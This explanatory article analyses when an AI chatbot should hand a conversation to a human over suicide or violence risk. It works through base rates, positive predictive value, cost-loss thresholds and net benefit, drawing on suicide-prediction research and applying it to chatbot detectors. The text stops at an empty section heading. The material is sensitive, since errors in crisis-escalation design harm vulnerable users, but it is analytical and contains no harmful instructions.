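# Deciding when an AI system should hand a conversation to a human

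## Hand-offs, base rates and thresholds

A hand-off is any step by which an AI system brings a human into a conversation. The system may offer the user a helpline, pass the conversation to a human reviewer, or alert someone outside it, such as a relative or the police. Chatbots need hand-offs because people tell them things that a friend or doctor would want to act on, for example that they are thinking of suicide or mean to hurt someone. The dangerous state is the condition a hand-off should catch, such as a present risk of suicide or of violence to others.

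Dangerous cases are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The first figure amounts to 1,500 people per million users each week. Any system that looks for them by reading text will produce both false alarms (hand-offs in cases that were not dangerous) and missed cases (dangerous cases with no hand-off). Whoever sets the trigger for a hand-off chooses how many of each to accept.

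### Three kinds of hand-off

One ChatGPT feature contains all three kinds. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how adults can nominate a friend, relative or caregiver as their trusted contact. ChatGPT already shows local helplines. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and a small team of trained people reviews the case. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message that includes none of the chat.

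Offering a helpline is the least intrusive of these steps. The user decides whether to call, nobody else learns anything, and a user who was never in danger can ignore the number. But Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) point out in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, that a system which ends the conversation and displays a crisis number may be abandoning someone at a bad moment. Clinicians prefer a "warm handoff", in which the provider connects the person directly to the next source of care.

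Human review takes staff time and intrudes on the user's privacy. A stranger reads what the user wrote, often without specific consent, and nobody can undo that. But if the reviewer finds nothing wrong, the matter can end there. A clinician could also join the conversation, though as of February 2026 Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no frontier lab that connected users directly to human support over self-harm.

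Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, distinguish two ways of telling a third party about a conversation. An "alert pathway" goes to guardians, chosen contacts or crisis services, and a "referral pathway" goes to the police or other authorities. Alerts mainly lead to care, while a referral can turn a conversation into evidence. The user picks a trusted contact, who must accept the role, according to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*. A company that refers a user to the police asks for no such agreement, and none of the six US companies whose policies Cheon and colleagues read disclosed whether it would tell the user afterwards. If an alert is mistaken, a relative can call the user and find that all is well. An arrest is much harder to reverse, which is one reason Cheon and colleagues would require a human to review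 every case before it goes to the police.

People at risk are divided on how much they want hand-offs. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental-health concerns who had used AI for emotional support, and asked them to rank six responses to an explicit disclosure of suicidal thoughts. Connecting the user to a human immediately came first for 21.8% and last for 24.8%. On average, participants with no suicidal thoughts in the past year ranked crisis resources and hand-offs 1.30 places above responses that kept the conversation going. The gap was 0.54 places among those with such thoughts, and 0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk. The disclosure was hypothetical, so the rankings may not match what people would do in a crisis. Even so, a service that waits for consent to a strong hand-off will probably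 get it least often from the people most likely to need one.

### Detecting a danger and predicting an act

Whether a person is in danger now and whether they will attempt suicide later are separate questions, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other. According to survey figures from SAMHSA (2026), the US federal agency for substance abuse and mental health, 13.9 million adults had serious thoughts of suicide in 2025, 4.9 million made a plan and 2.3 million attempted it. A system that identified exactly those 13.9 million people would detect serious suicidal thoughts perfectly, but if it predicted that they would all attempt suicide that year, it would be wrong about at least five in six of them.

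Psychiatric researchers have mostly studied the predictive question. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019), for instance, treated the expression of suicidal thoughts as a test for later suicide. Prediction is harder than diagnosis in medicine generally. According to *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024), diagnostic models sometimes have an AUC above 0.90, but models that forecast future outcomes rarely do. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random case above a random non-case.

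A chatbot has to detect that someone is at risk before it can hand the conversation to a human. If someone intends to die when they write at midnight but has changed their mind by morning, they were still in danger at midnight, and bringing in a human then was not a false alarm. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that people can move towards crisis and back to stability within a single conversation. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) applies the same logic in a test procedure that checks for evidence of current or future-oriented risk and does not treat a past disclosure alone as enough to confirm or dismiss risk.

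The drawback is that detections are hard to check, because there is usually no record of a person's state of mind at a given moment, as there is of a death. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time when they scored ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations as desirable or undesirable. They were judging responses rather than users, but they would probably also disagree at times about which users were in danger.

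### How a rare danger swamps an accurate detector

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are dangerous. The base rate, meaning the share in which the dangerous state is present, is 0.1%. The service runs a detector with a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of the dangerous conversations) and a specificity of 99% (it leaves 99% of the safe ones unflagged). Both figures sound excellent, and they produce this:

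| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous. Here it is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. The detector wrongly flags only 1% of safe conversations, but there are 999 safe conversations for each dangerous one, so false alarms outnumber true ones by about eleven to one.

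If the base rate falls tenfold, to 100 dangerous conversations in the million, the same detector flags 90 of them, along with 9,999 safe conversations. The PPV drops to 0.9%, with 111 false alarms for every true one. OpenAI makes the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Fanshawe and Fazel argue in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* that this problem recurs wherever the outcome is rare, in suicide prediction and well beyond it.

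The odds that a flagged case is dangerous equal the odds before the flag multiplied by sensitivity/(1 − specificity). Here the multiplier is 0.90/0.01, or 90, so a flag turns odds of 1 to 999 into odds of about 1 to 11. Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% lifts the PPV in the original example from 8% to 47%, while raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% lifts it only to 9%.

The detector flags 1.09% of conversations when 0.1% are dangerous, so its raw flag rate overstates how common danger is by a factor of about eleven. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its own prevalence figures substantially. False alarms also accumulate if the detector checks every message separately. With a 1% false-alarm rate per message and independent errors, a safe conversation of 20 messages has an 18% chance of being flagged at least once. Real errors would be correlated, so the true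 figure is presumably lower, but specificity measured on single messages is still a poor guide to how often safe conversations will be flagged.

### When a hand-off pays

A detector usually produces a score, and the service picks a threshold above which the system hands off the conversation. A lower threshold catches more dangerous cases but raises more false alarms, so the service has to weigh missed cases against false alarms when choosing one.

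Let H be the harm that a dangerous case does if nobody helps, e the share of that harm that a hand-off averts, and c the cost of any hand-off, whether or not the case was dangerous. Let p be the probability that this particular case is dangerous. Without a hand-off, the expected harm is pH. With one, the service pays c for certain and the remaining expected harm is p(1 − e)H. Handing off is better when

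c + p(1 − e)H < pH

which simplifies to c < peH, or

p > c/(eH).

Suppose the unaided harm is 100 times the cost of a hand-off, so H = 100c. If the human can avert all of the harm (e = 1), the threshold is 1%. If the human can avert only a fifth (e = 0.2), the threshold is 5%. If the human can avert only a hundredth (e = 0.01), the threshold is 100% and no hand-off is worthwhile. The right threshold therefore depends as much on what happens after the hand-off as on how bad the danger is, and a company cannot set it by studying its detector alone. Some machine-learning rules for deferring a decision to a specific human also model how accurate that human is.

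Forecasters know the version with e = 1 as the cost-loss rule. According to the appendix to *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, the optimal strategy is to act whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L, the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. The appendix treats ratios of about 0.01 to 0.2 as typical for severe weather. In the medical version, e can vary. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, start from the classic model of Pauker and Kassirer, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + benefit/harm). Substituting eH − c for the net benefit to someone in danger and c for the net harm to someone who is safe again gives c/(eH).

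Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn that if a doctor defines the disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent, the classic formula counts that outcome twice, once in the probability and once in the harm. The same mistake is easy to make with chatbots. If p is the probability that a user is in danger now, H has to be the average harm across everyone in that state, most of whom will not attempt suicide. The harm of a death has to be paired with the probability of a death. Pairing it with the probability of danger gives a threshold that is far too low.

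Because c and e differ between kinds of hand-off, one service needs several thresholds. If offering a helpline costs a hundredth as much as sending the police and averts a tenth as much harm, its threshold should be a tenth as high. The rule also works only if the predicted probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the event occurs. If cases scored at 5% turn out to be dangerous 1% of the time, a 5% threshold will trigger hand-offs that should not happen. Seyedsalehi and Fazel write that suicide-prediction research has almost entirely overlooked calibration, and that two models with similar AUCs can differ greatly in it.

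### Why a low PPV does not condemn a threshold

Whether a detector with a PPV of 8% is worth using depends on the stakes, even though more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong. In the table's example, with H still at 100c and e = 1, the 900 true alarms avert 90,000c of harm, compared with a total of 10,890c for all 10,890 hand-offs. With e = 0.2, the averted harm falls to 18,000c, which still exceeds the total for the hand-offs. The system breaks even when a hand-off averts about 12% of the harm. At the tenfold lower base rate, the same detector makes a slight net loss even with e = 1, because it averts 9,000c of harm and its hand-offs total 10,089c.

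Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, calculate this kind of threshold for the shepherd boy. A false alarm costs $60, because six villagers each lose an hour worth $10. A wolf eats three sheep, worth $600 in total. The boy should therefore raise the alarm whenever the probability of a wolf is above 10%, even if as many as 90% of his warnings are false.

Health economists have estimated comparable break-even points for suicide prevention in US primary care. Seyedsalehi and Fazel report that a model with 95% specificity that directs patients to safety planning and telephone calls needs a PPV of 0.8% for suicide attempts, or 0.07% for suicide deaths, to be cost-effective. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which takes more resources, the figures are 1.7% and 0.2%. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, a study of US veterans, calls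 the argument from low PPV "incorrect" and instead proposes measuring net benefit, which is the number of true alarms minus the number of false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by its relative cost.

A good PPV does not prove that a threshold is right, either. PPV is an average over everything the system flags, while the rule c/(eH) applies to each case. A system could have a PPV of 8% because it flags some near-certain cases along with thousands that have almost no chance of being dangerous, and it should stop flagging those thousands.

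False alarms matter mainly because they can change c and e. Roulston and Smith model a public that heeds warnings less as false alarms accumulate. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, the standard rule puts the threshold at 1%, but the best threshold rises to about 30% in a version of their model where the public is fairly tolerant and confident forecasts are common. When confident forecasts are scarce and the public is intolerant, raising the threshold saves less than 5% of the expected cost, so their result doesn't justify setting every threshold high. Reviewers and relatives might also become less responsive after repeated false alarms. Capacity also limits the choice of threshold. At ten minutes each, the 10,890 flags in the example would take a review team 1,815 hours. Health systems choose thresholds partly by how many patients they can serve, according to *Empirical evaluation of internal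 validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*.

### Why c, e and H are hard to measure

Only the ratio of c to H matters, so nobody has to put a dollar value on a life. Even the ratio is difficult to estimate. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* lists medical, monetary, psychosocial and opportunity costs that c may have to include. For a helpline number, c might be a moment's irritation. For a call to 911, the US emergency line, it can be far larger. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* cites arrests, injuries and shootings after police became involved. According to *Opening the Door Wider to Community Support*, mental illness or a substance use disorder was present in 21% of police-involved deaths, and many families are reluctant to call 911 at all.

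Hand-offs can also harm people whom the system never flags. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21.3% said they had turned to AI because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One respondent feared being admitted to hospital because nobody else could watch a husband with Alzheimer's. If people like this come to expect that a chatbot will report them, they may stop confiding in it, and c ought to include the resulting harm even though hand-off logs would not show it.

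The evidence on e is worse. In the same survey, 89.1% of participants had seen an AI suggest professional or crisis support, and nearly all of those approved. Yet the suggestion had no detectable association with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). Suggesting a friend, relative or peer was associated with twice the odds of contacting a trusted person. These are recollections from a single survey, and people in worse trouble may receive more referrals, so the data cannot establish what effect a referral has. Trials could, but as of 2024 Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no prospective study of how any suicide prediction model affected patients.

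A hand-off can make things worse. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy's *FAQ about Involuntary Hospitalization* reports the effects of involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation in cases where some physicians would have admitted the patient and others would not. Hospitalisation raised the risk of death by suicide or overdose over the next three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a baseline of 1.1%, and the risk of a violent-crime charge by 2.6 points, from 3.3%. They suggest lost earnings and housing as possible reasons. The result doesn't cover clear-cut emergencies or gentler steps such as a helpline. But where e is negative, no probability of danger justifies the hand-off, and the cases that a lower threshold adds are the borderline ones.

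H is partly a value judgement. *VERA-MH* (2026), a scheme for grading how chatbots respond to suicide risk, rates a failure to recognise risk as having high potential for harm, and a flag in a clearly benign context as suboptimal with low potential for harm. Most people would accept that ordering, but it doesn't settle whether a missed case is ten or a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold differs a hundredfold between those answers. H is also hard to measure, because it is the harm of a dangerous case that nobody helps. After a hand-off, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, and the service may never learn how a missed case ended.

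## Predicting suicide from health records

Psychiatrists faced the base-rate problem decades before chatbots existed. Albert Rosen's 1954 paper *Detection of Suicidal Patients* presented suicide as one example of the limits on predicting any infrequent event.

For *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983), Alex Pokorny followed 4,800 consecutive psychiatric inpatients at a US veterans' hospital. He used a wide range of rating scales, including most of the measures that earlier researchers had linked to suicide. Many of the measures correlated with later suicides, but no combination of them identified the individuals who would die. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) reports that he rated 803 men as high risk, and 30 of them (3.7%) died by suicide within five years, compared with 37 of the other 3,997 (0.9%). The high-risk men were four times as likely to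 die by suicide, yet 96% of the high-risk ratings were false alarms, and more than half of the suicides were among men he had not rated as high risk. Pokorny thought he might tolerate missing half of the suicides, but he considered a test with so many false alarms "simply not feasible".

Later researchers had far more data and did somewhat better. Nielssen and colleagues describe a study that applied machine learning to detailed Army personnel records to predict suicide among US soldiers in the year after they left psychiatric hospital. The 5% of admissions with the highest predicted risk accounted for slightly more than half of the suicides, but only 1.3% of that group died by suicide.

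### What 53 machine-learning studies found

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent synthesis. It pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 instances of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Most of the studies used electronic health records, insurance claims or national registries. Where a study reported several thresholds, Spittal and colleagues used the one that flags the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk, because researchers in this field commonly use it.

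Their main results are easiest to read with the likelihood ratio. The positive likelihood ratio, sensitivity/(1 − specificity), is the multiplier for odds introduced earlier. A ratio of 10 means the test flags people who go on to have the outcome ten times as often as people who do not. Pokorny flagged 45% of the men who died and 16% of the men who did not, a ratio of 2.7. The negative likelihood ratio, (1 − sensitivity)/specificity, is the multiplier for the odds of people the test does not flag. A ratio of 0.6 cuts their odds by 40%.

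| Outcome and study design | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive likelihood ratio | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort studies | 45% | 95% | 9.9 | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort studies | 46% | 95% | 9.4 | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control studies | 82% | 91% | 9.2 | 16% |
| Suicide or self-harm, cohort studies | 46% | 93% | 6.5 | 9% |

Sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82%, specificity from 91% to 95%, and PPV from 6% to 17%. The PPVs depend on the base rates in the cohort studies, which were 0.7% for suicide, 2.1% for self-harm and 1.6% for the two combined. The AUCs, between 0.69 and 0.93, look much better. These accuracy estimates are uncertain averages. The likelihood ratio for suicide could plausibly be anywhere from 3.8 to 21.9, and Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

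They then calculated the PPV that a model with a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than any of the pooled figures, would have in three cases. About 0.01% of the general population die by suicide in a year, which is odds of 1:9,999. A flag raises the odds to 10:9,999, for a PPV of 0.1%. Among people discharged from hospital after self-harm, about 2% die by suicide within a year. A flag raises their odds from 2:98 to 20:98, so 17% of flags are correct. For the same patients, another episode of self-harm has a base rate of 16%. A flag for that outcome raises the odds from 16:84 to 160:84, for a PPV of 66%. The PPV thus ranges from 0.1% to 66% with the same likelihood ratio, though much of the final jump comes from predicting a more common and usually less serious outcome.

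Clinicians mostly want to know about the next days or weeks, but PPV is lower over shorter periods because fewer people come to harm. Spittal and colleagues give the example of self-harm after discharge from a psychiatric hospital, which has a base rate of 6.5% over a year and 2.1% over four weeks. Even with a likelihood ratio of 20, the four-week PPV would be only 30%.

### Why case-control studies inflate PPV

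Some published models report PPVs of 80% or 90%. Many of these figures come from case-control studies, in which researchers recruit one group of people who had the outcome and another who did not. If the groups are the same size, the base rate in the sample is 50%, whatever it is in the population. The pooled case-control figures for self-harm are a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 91%. Among 100 cases and 100 controls, a model with those figures flags 82 cases and 9 controls, so its PPV is 90%. In a population where 2.1% of people harm themselves, the same sensitivity and specificity give a PPV of 16%.

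Spittal and colleagues could remove this distortion by recalculating every PPV with the cohort base rates. The gap in sensitivity is harder to correct. Pooled sensitivity for self-harm was 82% in case-control studies but 46% in cohort studies, with little difference in specificity. This may be partly because the controls in the case-control studies were too easy to distinguish from the cases. One small Turkish study among the 53 compared patients who had attempted suicide with healthy controls and reported a PPV of 83.5%. In a clinic, the hard task is to separate distressed patients who will attempt suicide from equally distressed patients who will not.

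### The case against sorting patients by risk

Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are not accurate enough to screen for people at risk or to decide who should receive intensive treatment. They found that the algorithms were about as accurate as the older paper scales, which have a poor record. Runeson, Odeberg and colleagues evaluated 15 such instruments in *Instruments for the assessment of suicide risk* (2017), and none met the minimum they had set of 80% sensitivity and 50% specificity. The SAD PERSONS Scale, a checklist, caught 15% of later suicide attempts. The Manchester Self-Harm Rule caught 97% but also flagged 80% of the patients who made no further attempt.

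Clinical guidelines in several countries took the same view before the new review appeared. According to Spittal and colleagues, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Psychiatrists advise against using risk categories to allocate aftercare to people who have harmed themselves. NICE recommends that a mental health professional carry out a psychosocial assessment of every patient to understand why they harmed themselves and what they need. Spittal and colleagues would also offer every patient treatment for any risk factors that can be changed, and aftercare that has worked in trials.

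Official advice on assessing suicide risk varies. Lundahl (2025), in *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals*, says that England still expects clinicians to write "risk formulations" that draw on much the same factors as the discouraged tools, and that risk assessment remains mandatory in many other countries. In the US, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, recommends that behavioural health services ask all patients over 12 about suicidal thoughts. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, found too little evidence in 2022 to recommend for or against screening the population for suicide risk, according to *Prevalence of suicide risk among a national sample of individuals*. Asking people about suicidal thoughts is a different practice from ranking them with an algorithm, so a guideline can sensibly favour one without the other.

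Nielssen and colleagues make the best argument for treating all patients alike. Most patients flagged as high risk will not die by suicide, so any intervention aimed at them has to be both effective and benign. But if a service has such an intervention, it is hard to justify withholding it from unflagged patients, who are also many times more likely to die by suicide than the general public.

### Probabilities and net benefit

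Seyedsalehi and Fazel think critics have wrongly focused on models that label people "high risk" or "low risk". These labels treat everyone in a group as identical, and treat two people just either side of the cut-off as quite different. Seyedsalehi and Fazel would rather have the probability itself. For example, OxSATS, an 11-item calculator based on data from more than 37,000 people in Sweden, estimates the chance of suicide in the year after self-harm. A clinician can compare its estimate with a threshold that suits the decision and the patient. The threshold for hospital admission might be higher for someone with plenty of support at home.

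Sensitivity, specificity and PPV all depend on where somebody put the cut-off, so Seyedsalehi and Fazel would first check how well the model ranks patients and whether its probabilities are calibrated. They would then work out whether using it does more good than harm. One measure for this is net benefit. For N patients and a threshold probability t, it is

Net benefit = (true alarms / N) − (false alarms / N) × t/(1 − t)

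The factor t/(1 − t) converts false alarms into the same units as true ones. Someone who would intervene at a 1% probability but no lower accepts 99 false alarms for each true one, so each false alarm counts 1/99 as much as a true one. Because the threshold comes from the cost rule c/(eH), net benefit already reflects how much the intervention costs and how much harm it averts.

Spittal and colleagues' pooled figures for suicide illustrate this. Among 100,000 patients with a base rate of 0.7%, 700 will die by suicide. A model with 45% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 315 of them, along with 4,965 other patients. The table compares three policies by their net benefit, multiplied by 100,000.

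| Threshold that suits the intervention | Treat those flagged | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (very cheap or very effective) | 310 | 601 | 0 |
| 1% | 265 | −303 | 0 |
| 10% (costly, harmful or weak) | −237 | −10,333 | 0 |

The best policy is to treat everyone at a threshold of 0.1%, as Nielssen and colleagues would recommend, and no one at 10%. The model is useful only at thresholds between about 0.4% and 6%. The lower limit is the risk of suicide among unflagged patients, and the upper limit is the PPV. Below this range even unflagged patients are at high enough risk to treat, and above it even flagged patients are not. For Pokorny's men the range was 0.9% to 3.7%.

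This calculation holds the model's cut-off fixed. The model's user can widen the useful range by moving the cut-off to match each intervention, but only if the model produces calibrated probabilities.

### How low a PPV can pay

In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (2021), Ross, Zuromski and colleagues calculated how accurate suicide risk prediction would need to be to be cost-effective in US primary care. They simulated a population with 1,000 levels of true suicide risk. Anyone the prediction model flagged would have an extra appointment, costing $76, and then be offered one of two interventions. One was a safety plan with follow-up phone calls, which cost $96 and cut suicide attempts by 17%. The other was a course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which cost $1,088 and cut attempts by 53%. They counted a programme as cost-effective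 if it cost no more than $150,000 per quality-adjusted life-year, a unit that combines length and quality of life.

This simulation produced the break-even PPVs quoted earlier, which were 0.8% for suicide attempts and 0.07% for suicide deaths with the calls, and about twice as high with CBT. At 95% specificity, a model reaches them with a sensitivity of 17% for the calls and 36% for CBT. Several existing models met these thresholds. At the same specificity, published models had PPVs of 2–6% for attempts and 0.1–0.3% for deaths. Ross and colleagues note that doctors already act on risks of this size in other areas of medicine. For example, US guidelines recommend anticoagulants for patients with an irregular heartbeat once their annual risk of stroke exceeds 0.6–2%.

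The benefits would be modest. With a model at 95% specificity and 25% sensitivity, the calls would reduce the suicide rate of 15.3 per 100,000 people a year by 0.5, and CBT would reduce it by 1.6. The required accuracy depends on how well the intervention works, as the cost rule implies. When Ross and colleagues halved the effect of the calls, the required PPV for attempts doubled to 1.6%. With a stricter limit of $50,000 per quality-adjusted life-year, the model would need a sensitivity of at least 57% for the calls to be cost-effective. None of the three published models they compared had reached that at 95% specificity.

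The weakest part of the estimate is the effect of treatment. Most of the trials behind it recruited people who had sought help in an emergency department, often after a suicide attempt. Nobody had shown that a phone call works equally well for people an algorithm identified from a primary-care database. Ross and colleagues also left out possible harms, such as stigma, because they lacked data. They considered large-scale use premature and recommended pilots.

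A later cost study shows how much a tool's estimated savings can depend on assumptions about care without it. Botchway, Tsiachristas and colleagues (2022), in *Cost-effectiveness of implementing a suicide prediction tool (OxMIS) in severe mental illness*, modelled a tool that estimates the one-year risk of suicide for people with schizophrenia-spectrum or bipolar disorders. In their main analysis, OxMIS saved £599 per patient. But they assumed that clinicians without it would give a £1,615 high-risk care plan to half of all patients, while clinicians with it would give the plan to a quarter. That assumption alone saves about £404. Nearly all of the rest comes from assuming that an OxMIS assessment costs £57 and an ordinary one £253. The saving would disappear in a service that already gave the plan to only a quarter of its patients and assessed them just as cheaply.

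### Most models have never faced a proper test

Defenders of prediction are at least as critical of the quality of the research as its opponents are. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, reviewed 167 models. Only 14 (8%) had been tested on new populations. Developers had checked calibration for 15 (9%) and had published only 28 in a form that others could use. All of the development studies and 27 of the 29 external tests were at high risk of bias.

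Some of the faults would make a model unusable in a clinic. Several teams used data recorded right up to a suicide attempt, but nobody can know in advance when an attempt will happen. Others rebalanced their training data so that suicides were as common as non-suicides or counted for as much, which makes predicted risks far too high unless the developers correct them afterwards. Developers rebalanced the data for 41 models and corrected the predicted risks for only one.

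Seyedsalehi and colleagues nevertheless found five models that ranked patients well and were adequately calibrated on new data. One is OxMIS, and the other four predict suicide attempts or deaths in the 90 days after a medical visit. But the models for suicide deaths overestimated risk two- to fourfold among the highest-scoring 0.5% of patients. These errors matter a great deal because the patients with the highest scores receive the most intrusive interventions.

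Two of the reviewers, Fanshawe and Fazel, helped develop OxMIS, the tool examined in the only two external tests that the reviewers rated at low risk of bias. On the other side, Greg Carter co-wrote Spittal's review and was also lead author on the Australian and New Zealand guideline that the review supports.

### Where the two sides disagree

Seyedsalehi and colleagues' review found a median AUC of 0.81 in external tests, close to the 0.80 that Spittal and colleagues report for self-harm in cohort studies. Both groups also found low PPVs and poor research. The dispute is over how high a PPV has to be. Spittal and colleagues write that PPV would be high enough to be clinically useful only with a likelihood ratio of at least 50 and a base rate of at least 6.5%, or a ratio of at least 20 and a base rate of at least 16%. Either combination gives a PPV of about 78%, whereas Ross and colleagues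 ask for a PPV of 0.8%.

Evidence about the models can't explain a hundredfold gap like that. A requirement of 78% makes sense if the intervention's downsides are nearly as large as the harm it would prevent in a true case. That might be true of compulsory admission, since there is evidence that it can raise the risk of death in borderline cases, but it isn't true of a phone call. Seyedsalehi and Fazel are right that nobody can call a PPV too low without naming the intervention.

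The critics have a better argument about patients who are already in care. Among people discharged after self-harm, 2% die by suicide within a year. With the pooled negative likelihood ratio of 0.6, a patient whom the model does *not* flag still has a risk of about 1.2%. That is 17 times the 0.07% risk at which Ross and colleagues found safety planning and phone calls worthwhile. Their costs are American and the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to leave a lot of room for error. If help is cheap and safe, it makes economic sense to offer it to everyone in this population, and a model would only exclude some of them. In US primary care, where about 0.015% of patients die by suicide in a year, calling everyone would not be worth the cost, so some way of choosing patients is necessary.

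Scarce treatments are a harder case. Spittal and colleagues object, correctly, that if a service reserves intensive care for the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk, most of it will go to people who did not need it, and most of the people who did will miss out. But a service that can treat only 5% of its patients will miss most of the people who need care under any rule. In the example of 100,000 patients, the model flags 5.3% of patients, and they include 45% of those who later die by suicide, about eight and a half times as many as random selection would find. But the relevant comparison is with clinicians' judgement. Botchway and colleagues cite a UK survey in which clinicians had rated about nine in ten people who died by suicide as being at low or no immediate risk. This doesn't show that a model would do better, because we can't work out from this figure how many other patients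 the clinicians flagged.

The remaining question is what actually happens to people after a service flags them. Lundahl accepts that a low PPV could be tolerable if a flag led to harmless and helpful care, but argues that in practice flags often lead to hospital admission, sometimes by force, and to decisions that protect clinicians from blame. Defenders of prediction tools usually imagine that a flag leads to a phone call. Trials of the tools in actual use could show which view is more accurate, but such trials are lacking.

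### What carries over to a chatbot

The same arithmetic applies to detecting crisis conversations. At the base rate of 0.15% that OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT's weekly users, a detector with a likelihood ratio of 10 would have a PPV of 1.5%. The case-control problem applies too. If a developer tests a detector on equal numbers of crisis and ordinary conversations, they can infer almost nothing about live traffic from the resulting PPV, and ordinary conversations that are easy to classify will make even the sensitivity and specificity look too good. Training the detector on balanced data would distort its probabilities, as it did for the suicide models.

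Here too, a flag is useful only within a range of risk thresholds. The hypothetical detector in the previous section, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, had a PPV of 8% and left a risk of about 0.01% among the conversations it did not flag. It would therefore be worth using for any hand-off with a threshold between 0.01% and 8%. If the threshold is lower, the service should offer the hand-off to every user, which could be sensible for something like a permanent link to a helpline. If the threshold is higher, the service should not act on the flag alone.

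The pooled accuracy figures for health-record models do not apply to chatbots. Health-record models use diagnoses, prescriptions and past visits to predict an event that may be months away, and some of their errors are unavoidable because people's lives change in the meantime. A chatbot has to recognise a danger that already exists from what someone is writing now. A user's statement that they intend to kill themselves tonight is much stronger evidence about their present state than a two-year-old prescription. The share of users in present danger that a chatbot would recognise could therefore be higher or lower than the 45% sensitivity reported for predicting suicide within a year.

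Predicting a later suicide is still hard when a person has disclosed suicidal thoughts. One item of the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, covers recent thoughts of death or self-harm. Runeson and colleagues report that among 84,418 patients, of whom 46 died by suicide, the item had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 70% for suicide. They rated the certainty of this evidence as low. The likelihood ratio is 2.7, about the same as Pokorny's, and only around one in 700 flagged patients died by suicide. A company that treated every expression of suicidal thoughts as a forecast of death would be wrong almost every time. Many of the flagged patients might still have welcomed help when they filled in the form.

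A chatbot also lacks the patient history that a hospital has. The yearly risk of suicide is about 200 times higher for someone recently discharged after self-harm than for a member of the general public. Hospital records show which patients were recently discharged, but a chatbot usually has this information only if the user mentions it, so the same ambiguous sentence can come from two people with very different risks. Concealment is also a bigger problem for a chatbot. Pokorny expected to miss some suicides because patients hide their plans. A health-record model can still flag such a patient because of a previous attempt, but a detector that reads only the conversation has no record of that attempt unless the user mentions it.

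The guidelines' main remedy is a full human assessment for everyone, which is possible for patients who arrive at a hospital after self-harm but not for hundreds of millions of chatbot users. A chatbot can easily do one part of that assessment, which is to ask the user directly. Spittal and colleagues describe screening programmes in which an algorithm's flag leads to a further assessment before anyone decides on treatment, and a chatbot could likewise ask its question before it brings in a human. Suppose the imaginary detector has flagged a conversation, so that the probability of danger is 8%, and that a worrying answer to the question has a likelihood ratio of 10. Such an answer raises the probability to 47%, enough to justify a much more intrusive hand-off. This calculation assumes that the question and the detector make unrelated mistakes, which won't be true for a user who is hiding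 something, since a person who disguised their intent in the first message may well deny it in the next.

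## Two health systems that act on suicide predictions

The US Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the country's largest integrated health system, has acted on suicide predictions since 2017 through its REACH VET programme. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville tested suicide-risk alerts to clinicians in a randomised trial in 2022 and 2023. Both cases have data on what people did after a model flagged a patient, which most prediction research lacks.

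### How REACH VET works

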